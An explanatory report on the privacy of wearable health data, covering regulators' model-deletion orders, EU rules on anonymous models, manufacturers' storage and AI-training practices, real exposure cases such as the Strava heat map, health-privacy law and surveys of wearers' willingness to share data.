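Regulators can avoid the difficulties of unlearning by ordering a company to destroy the whole model. In 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo over a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The companies had to pay $1.5 million, delete the data they had illegally collected from children under 13, and destroy any algorithms built on those data.

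The Kurbo app tracked children's food intake, activity and weight, according to *FTC Sanctions WW International for exploiting children’s personal data*, so its data resembles wearable data. The case doesn't show that anybody destroyed a model. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out in *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) that the FTC never alleged that Kurbo had trained or used algorithms on the data.

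The Everalbum case is clearer. According to Mintz (2024), another law firm, a 2021 settlement gave the company ninety days to delete any models developed even partly with illegally collected user data. In January 2022 the company, by then renamed Paravision, confirmed in its own compliance report that it had done so.

The FTC may use this remedy less in future. According to Law360, Commissioner Mark Meador said in 2026 that data and algorithm deletion "are viewed as the more extreme measures", but that all options remained available. The orders also concern data that companies obtained or used improperly. They don't give a customer who agreed to the training a right to have the model destroyed if she changes her mind.

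### When a model counts as anonymous in Europe

European authorities can also order a company to delete a model. Under Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), if a company has trained a model on unlawfully processed data, the authority can order it to erase that data or, if that isn't possible, the whole dataset, the model, or both. The order has to be proportionate, and the EDPB says authorities may consider whether retraining would solve the problem. The developer may also have to notify other companies that use the model.

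The woman's right to erasure covers the model itself only if the model still contains her personal data. In the EDPB's view, training data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reproduce it. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant risk that somebody could extract personal data from the model or obtain it through queries. Authorities should consider all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use, including their cost and the available technology. They may require a public model to withstand more attacks than one that only employees can use.

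This standard concerns what people can find out from a model, whereas exact unlearning removes the deleted data's influence on it. A model could keep a slight influence from every wearer and still be anonymous. The GDPR would then not apply to the use of that model, even if the company had trained it unlawfully. The company has to support its claim of anonymity with evidence, and the published membership tests on movement models are too weak to confirm or refute such a claim. The EDPB mentions unlearning among the extra safeguards a company might adopt, but does not set a general rule requiring retraining after every deletion request.

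The law may soon change. On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed their position on amending the GDPR, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Under it, a company that finds health data in its AI training data would have to delete them. If deletion were technically impossible, the company would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties, as KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains. Suppression of the kind ERASE provides would then be acceptable. The European Commission had proposed an exception that would be easier for a company to claim, applying wherever removal required "disproportionate effort", as quoted by the dentists' association CED (2026).

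Neither version was written for companies that deliberately train on health data. A Council of the EU paper describes the Commission's proposal as covering only sensitive data that remain in a company's datasets although the company doesn't aim to process them. A watch manufacturer that trains a model on pulse recordings to detect illness would need another legal basis, such as consent.

The governments' position might also affect the research partner's copy. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments keep the GDPR's definition of personal data. But KIberblick explains that data without names would not count as personal for a recipient who can't identify the people in them. A partner with nameless gait recordings might then have no duty to delete them, at least until it obtained named recordings to match them with. The EDPB is preparing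 guidelines on anonymisation that take account of the EU Court of Justice's September 2025 ruling in *EDPS v SRB*. None of the amendments is law yet, and the European Parliament expects to settle its position on them in February 2027.

### How permanent the exposure is

People can't replace their gait or heartbeat as they would a stolen password, so a copied recording could help to identify someone for as long as their body keeps the same pattern. Researchers have rarely tested matching beyond a few weeks, so how long a recording remains useful for identification is unknown. Ageing, injury and illness all change how people walk, and matching accuracy already falls from one day to the next.

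Health information loses its value at different rates. A two-year-old recording reveals little about a person's present mood or sleep, but evidence of a past pregnancy or a chronic illness may remain sensitive for life, and newer models may detect more such evidence in the same recording.

Of the three meanings of "cannot be removed", only the one about copies is strictly true. The law can make known holders delete their copies, but nobody can prove that no copy remains.

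A trained model need not keep traces of a wearer's data. Exact retraining without the data removes its influence from that model, and the model can also be destroyed. In practice, traces can remain if retraining costs too much or older versions stay in use. Private and useful information can sometimes be separated. A watch that sends only an activity label leaves out the details of the wearer's gait, and a filter can hide some chosen traits from some attackers. These measures have to come before the raw recording leaves the watch, because filtering a later copy doesn't change the original.

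## What is known about wearable products in use

The laboratory attacks all assume that someone has access to a recording, a model or an update. Most public information about that access in commercial watches, bands and rings comes from manufacturers' documents and from outsiders who compare them. Klosowski (2026), in *Most Smart Watches, Rings, and Bands Lack Basic Transparency Reports*, compared ten companies for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group. Nine of the ten can read the health data their customers store online.

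### Where readings go by default

Apple is the exception. The Health app on an iPhone collects readings from the owner's Apple Watch and encrypts them whenever the phone is locked. If the owner uses iCloud, Apple's online storage, the phone also backs up the readings there by default. According to Apple's *Health App & Privacy*, the company cannot read this copy if the owner has turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The copy is then end-to-end encrypted, meaning that only the owner's devices hold the keys. Most accounts already use two-factor authentication. The owner can also turn off the iCloud copy and keep everything on the phone.

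Apple's encryption stops protecting the data once the owner shares it. An app such as Strava, which records and publishes workouts, can copy readings from the Health app to its own servers if the owner gives it permission. Deleting the Health app does not withdraw that permission. If a patient stops sharing with a hospital, the hospital can keep the data it has already received. If the owner stops sharing with a friend, the friend's phone deletes the shared history, but Apple can't delete screenshots the friend has taken.

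Google saves steps, heart rate, sleep stages and weight from Fitbit and Pixel devices, and precise location if the user allows it. According to Google's *FAQs on Privacy*, updated in May 2026, Google keeps health and wellness data until the user deletes them or leaves the service. Leaving does not delete data that the user earlier allowed other Google services to use. Google's AI health coach can use all the health data in an account once the user turns it on, and turning it off does not delete any data. After 30 days, Google deletes the approximate location that it collects for the coach.

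Some people get their Fitbit from an employer or insurer. These organisations may give Google the person's name and email address to check eligibility, and they can receive health data if the wearer agrees. If the wearer shares enough detail, the organisation would then hold named data that could help re-identify the wearer.

On a support page for Hong Kong, Samsung says its Health app stores data on the smartphone. Samsung's deletion instructions, updated in July 2026, cover data on the phone, in the app and on Samsung's servers. Both descriptions can be accurate, because syncing with a Samsung account puts a second copy online.

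Mozilla's *Oura Ring Privacy Review* found no way to use an Oura ring without uploading biometric data to the company's servers. The ring still uploads data if the owner has no subscription, but the owner then has to file a request to see the data, which can take several days. A few Garmin and Polar watches work without an online account, but some of them can't sync with a phone app unless the data also go online.

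### Readings that companies collect to train models

Apple and Google both collect sensor data to develop new features, separately from the copy customers see. Apple does this through a setting called Improve Health & Activity. Apple's *Improve Health & Activity & Privacy*, dated October 2026, explains that people who turn it on may send Apple raw and analysed readings, including pulse-sensor, accelerometer and gyroscope data. Apple can use these readings to build models for the Health app. End-to-end encryption of the iCloud copy doesn't protect the data sent through this setting, because Apple has to be able to read it to use it.

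The same programme can collect age, sex, height, weight, pregnancy status, falls, and the risk category from a mental health questionnaire. Apple could use these facts as labels when training a model. Apple states that the data "does not include personal data" and may be combined on the device before it is sent. But Apple's description omits the sampling rate and how long the company keeps the readings, so an outsider can't judge whether a walking pattern in the readings could identify someone.

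Google asks users for consent to use their data in research. Those who agree contribute sensor readings, location, reproductive health data, conversations with the coach and any medical records they have imported. Google removes names and email addresses and uses the rest to develop products, including ones it sells to businesses. It is unclear from Google's wording whether it might publish the data or only findings based on them. If someone withdraws, Google stops using their data for research, but its FAQ does not describe removing the data's influence from models already trained. Google also aggregates data to improve its existing algorithms. It lists this under ordinary uses of the service rather than under the research consent.

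In July 2026, Samsung Health users began to see a switch labelled "Consent to the Use of Health Data for AI Training and Modelling", Android Authority (2026) reported. Anyone who turned it off was warned that they could no longer sync their health data and that Samsung would delete it unless the law required otherwise. Malwarebytes' *Samsung backs down on threat to delete health data* (2026) describes a backlash and Samsung's quick reversal.

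Samsung said the warning referred only to a separate dataset for AI development. According to TechRepublic's *Samsung Says Health AI Opt-Out Will Not Delete User Records*, a test by the website SamMobile found that records stayed visible and kept syncing after a user withdrew consent. The notice was apparently badly worded rather than a real threat, but anyone who agreed because of it did so under a false impression of what would happen if they refused. Samsung has not published a full list of the regions affected.

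### Two comparisons of manufacturers

Klosowski's comparison covers end-to-end encryption, local storage, and how openly companies deal with government requests for data. A transparency report lists how often a company receives such requests and how often it hands over data.

Doherty, Baldwin and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy in consumer wearable technologies*, assessed the privacy policies of 17 manufacturers against 24 criteria, including data sharing, retention, deletion, encryption and breach notification. On each criterion, they gave a company one point for low risk, two for some concerns or three for high risk, so totals could range from 24 to 72. The table combines the two comparisons, using the totals listed by Notebookcheck.

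| Company | End-to-end encryption | Transparency reports | Promises to tell users of government requests | Policy risk score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Yes, in the Health app | Yes | Yes | 35 |
| Google | No | Yes | Yes | 33 (Fitbit separately: 43) |
| Oura | No | No, but considering it | Yes, since June 2026 | 38 |
| Polar | No | No | None found | 38 |
| Garmin | No | No | None found | 41 |
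| Samsung | Not compared | Not compared | Not compared | 47 |
| Coros | No | No | None found | 50 |
| Whoop | No | No | Yes | 50 |
| Suunto | No | No, but open to it | None found | 53 |
| Amazfit | No | No | None found | 60 (as Xiaomi) |
| Hume | No | No | None found | Not scored |

Google has the best score even though it can read its customers' stored health data and Apple cannot. This is because the score weights every criterion equally. Letting people register without a government identity document counts as much as encryption, and 16 of the 17 companies were rated low risk on the registration criterion. Clear wording also earns points, so a policy that plainly describes extensive collection can do better on several criteria than a vague policy from a company that collects less.

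The scores on individual criteria are more useful than the totals. Thirteen companies were rated high risk on transparency reports, eleven on public processes for reporting security flaws, and ten on breach notification. Only four were rated high risk on deletion. Fewer than half of the policies described how the company encrypts data. Doherty and colleagues assessed each company's global policy without its regional additions, so a customer in Europe or California may have rights that the scores don't reflect.

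Neither comparison checked what data the devices send. CyberInsider points out that Klosowski relied on published policies and companies' replies, not on a technical audit, and most of the companies did not reply. Doherty and colleagues call the gap between policy and practice their main limitation, and their examples involve the two companies with the best scores. Google settled with 40 US states for $391.5 million in 2022 because it kept tracking people who had turned off its Location History setting. Apple settled a class action for $95 million in 2025 over conversations that its voice assistant Siri had recorded by accident, some of them on Apple Watches. Apple's policy at the time did not disclose that contractors would listen to recordings. Doherty and colleagues want future reviews to examine code, server logs and subcontractors.

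### How far companies use federated learning

No manufacturer appears to have published an account of using federated learning to train an activity-recognition or health model on its customers' watches. The documented deployments use other kinds of data. Google trains the language models in Gboard, its Android keyboard, with federated learning and differential privacy, as McMahan described at a 2024 Apple workshop. Synced (2021) reported on an Apple system that uses results from many devices to adjust news recommendations and speech recognition. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application*, by Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, describes another Apple system, which trains a model that selects apps.

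The best-documented health project comes closer, but it trained no model and used phones. *Adherence to non-pharmaceutical interventions following COVID-19 vaccination* (Rader, Sehgal and colleagues, 2024) used an Android app, Google Health Studies, to study how Americans behaved before and after vaccination. Participants' phones recorded how long they spent at home and at work and how many places they visited. The researchers sent a question to the phones, and each phone calculated its own answer. Secure aggregation gave the server only the total, and the server added random noise before the researchers saw it. Google's announcement of the study described the method as "federated learning and analytics", but Rader and colleagues report only the analytics, meaning statistics calculated across devices.

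The researchers' experience shows the drawbacks of this kind of protection outside a laboratory. Of 9,318 people who consented, 3,808 contributed to the final query, and the researchers captured only about 30% of the outcome data. Some participants skipped surveys, and some phones were switched off or lacked the right permissions. The noise was the same size for every group, so results for small groups were the least accurate. An error of five people changes a percentage by 0.5 points in a group of 1,000, but by 25 points in a group of 20. The researchers also could not adjust later for factors they had not planned for, because they never had the individual records.

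One of these losses also benefited privacy. If someone uninstalled the app before the final calculation, their data disappeared from the study because no central copy existed. Few wearable products can offer anything similar.

The nearest example on actual watches is a campus trial described by Geng, Tang and colleagues (2024) in *Demo*. They gave 100 smartwatches to volunteers at Duke Kunshan University in China. Their app, FedCampus, processed the watch data with differential privacy and used the results for federated learning and analytics, including sleep and activity tracking. This research project shows that such a system can run on ordinary phones and watches, but it does not show that any manufacturer has adopted one.

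The attacks on model updates apply to federated learning, which researchers have built for wearables but manufacturers are not publicly known to use in the products they sell. Some may use it without saying so, since companies don't have to disclose how they train their models. Apple and Google don't need to reconstruct a signal from gradients, because participants in their programmes upload sensor readings directly. Membership inference is more relevant to current products because it does not depend on federated training.

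### How wearable data have exposed people

In the best-known case, people noticed in January 2018 that a public "heat map" of exercise routes from Strava showed the outlines of military bases in places such as Syria and Afghanistan. Strava had merged the routes and left out names and activities marked private. Those steps protect privacy in a city with thousands of runners, but in a desert where soldiers are almost the only people with fitness trackers, the combined map shows where the soldiers run. The cause was location data and sharing settings that included users unless they opted out.

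Individual profiles can reveal more. In 2024 the French newspaper *Le Monde* used public Strava accounts to follow bodyguards of the French and American presidents, and through them the presidents' movements. Again nobody had to attack a model, because the bodyguards had published their runs themselves, probably without considering that this could reveal where the presidents were.

Courts have used tracker data as evidence about a person's movements. In 2022, a Connecticut jury convicted Richard Dabate of murdering his wife after prosecutors showed that her Fitbit's ordinary step record included steps from well after the time he said an intruder had shot her. EFF notes that police can seek such data through a subpoena or warrant, and that the surveillance company Penlink promotes wearables to investigators as an "overlooked source". End-to-end encryption would prevent a manufacturer from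 handing over readable data, but police could still get it from an unlocked phone or another app. Agencies may not need a court order. Doherty and colleagues cite research reporting that US law enforcement has bought commercial data, including data from wearables, to track people's locations.

Data can also leak from a company the wearer has barely heard of. In 2021 a platform that let people sync health data between services exposed more than 61 million stored records from users of Fitbit and Apple devices. Neither manufacturer caused the breach. Doherty and colleagues also describe this as 61 million users, which is probably a slip, since one person can have many records.

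Other disputes have concerned companies' deliberate use of data. In 2021 the FTC settled with Flo Health, whose period-tracking app had promised to keep health data private but passed some of it to firms including Facebook and Google. Flo is not a wearable, but watches now record menstrual cycles too. In 2023 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints against Fitbit in three EU countries, arguing that users had to accept the transfer of their data abroad and could withdraw consent only by deleting their accounts.

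The Siri settlement is the only case here that involved a model's mistake, as the assistant wrongly detected that someone had addressed it. Even then, the exposure came from contractors hearing recordings, not from anything the model had retained from training.

There appears to be no recorded case of membership inference or gradient inversion against a wearable product outside research. This fits the other evidence, since raw data and public profiles are much easier to exploit. But it is weak evidence that such attacks never happen, because someone who copies a model from a watch and tests it at home leaves no sign that the wearer or manufacturer could notice. Database theft is easier to detect because the stolen data sometimes turns up for sale.

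### Which health-privacy laws apply

The main US health-privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), mostly does not apply to consumer wearables (Data Privacy + Security Insider, 2026). It covers health-care providers, health insurers and the firms that handle data for them, so protection depends on who holds the information, not on how sensitive it is. Google warns American users that medical records they import into Google Health lose HIPAA protection there, although the hospital's own copy can still be protected. If a wearer sends heart readings to a hospital, HIPAA covers the hospital's copy.

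Other American laws fill part of the gap. The FTC can act against companies that deceive customers, as it did with Flo, and its Health Breach Notification Rule requires many health apps outside HIPAA to report breaches, including unauthorised sharing. Washington and Nevada have consumer health data laws, and California's general privacy law also applies to many manufacturers. Samsung publishes a separate US statement on consumer health data, which lists vital signs and reproductive health among the data the company may collect. EFF's statement that wearables have no special health-related privacy protections is therefore too broad for some states, but it fairly describes what many Americans can expect.

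In the European Union, the GDPR applies to wearable companies whether or not a doctor is involved. It treats health data as a special category, which a company may process only under listed conditions such as explicit consent. A heart-disease score clearly qualifies as health data. It is less obvious that raw accelerometer readings do until someone uses them to infer an illness, and by then the company has already collected them. Doherty and colleagues argue that neither the GDPR nor the American laws were designed for continuous streams of data that pass through several companies. The noyb complaints against Fitbit show that consent under the GDPR can be disputed even when a company has a detailed policy.

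### What wearers say they accept

Surveys give some idea of how people feel about sharing wearable data. *Everyone says they want to share wearable data with doctors* (McNeal, 2026) reports on a Yale study in *JAMA Network Open* that used answers from 17,395 American adults in three survey rounds.

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to share tracked data with clinicians | 81.3% | 78.7% | 73.4% |
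| Had shared such data in the past year | 14.2% | 19.0% | 19.2% |

Willingness to share their data fell by about eight percentage points among users, while the use of wearables rose from 30.2% to 41.1%. People who bought devices later may have been more cautious, and existing owners may also have changed their minds. Many doctors may never have asked for the data, so the low rate of sharing doesn't show that people were insincere. People with better digital skills were more willing to share, but not more likely to have done so.

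The question was about clinicians, who have a duty of confidentiality and an obvious reason to look at the data, so a "yes" does not extend to manufacturers that train models, let alone employers or insurers. The anger at Samsung suggests that some customers see AI training differently, although online complaints don't show how many. Clicking "agree" doesn't establish informed consent either. The policies in Doherty and colleagues' review averaged 6,113 words, or about 26 minutes of reading, and earlier research they cite found that up to 97% of people accept such terms without fully understanding them.
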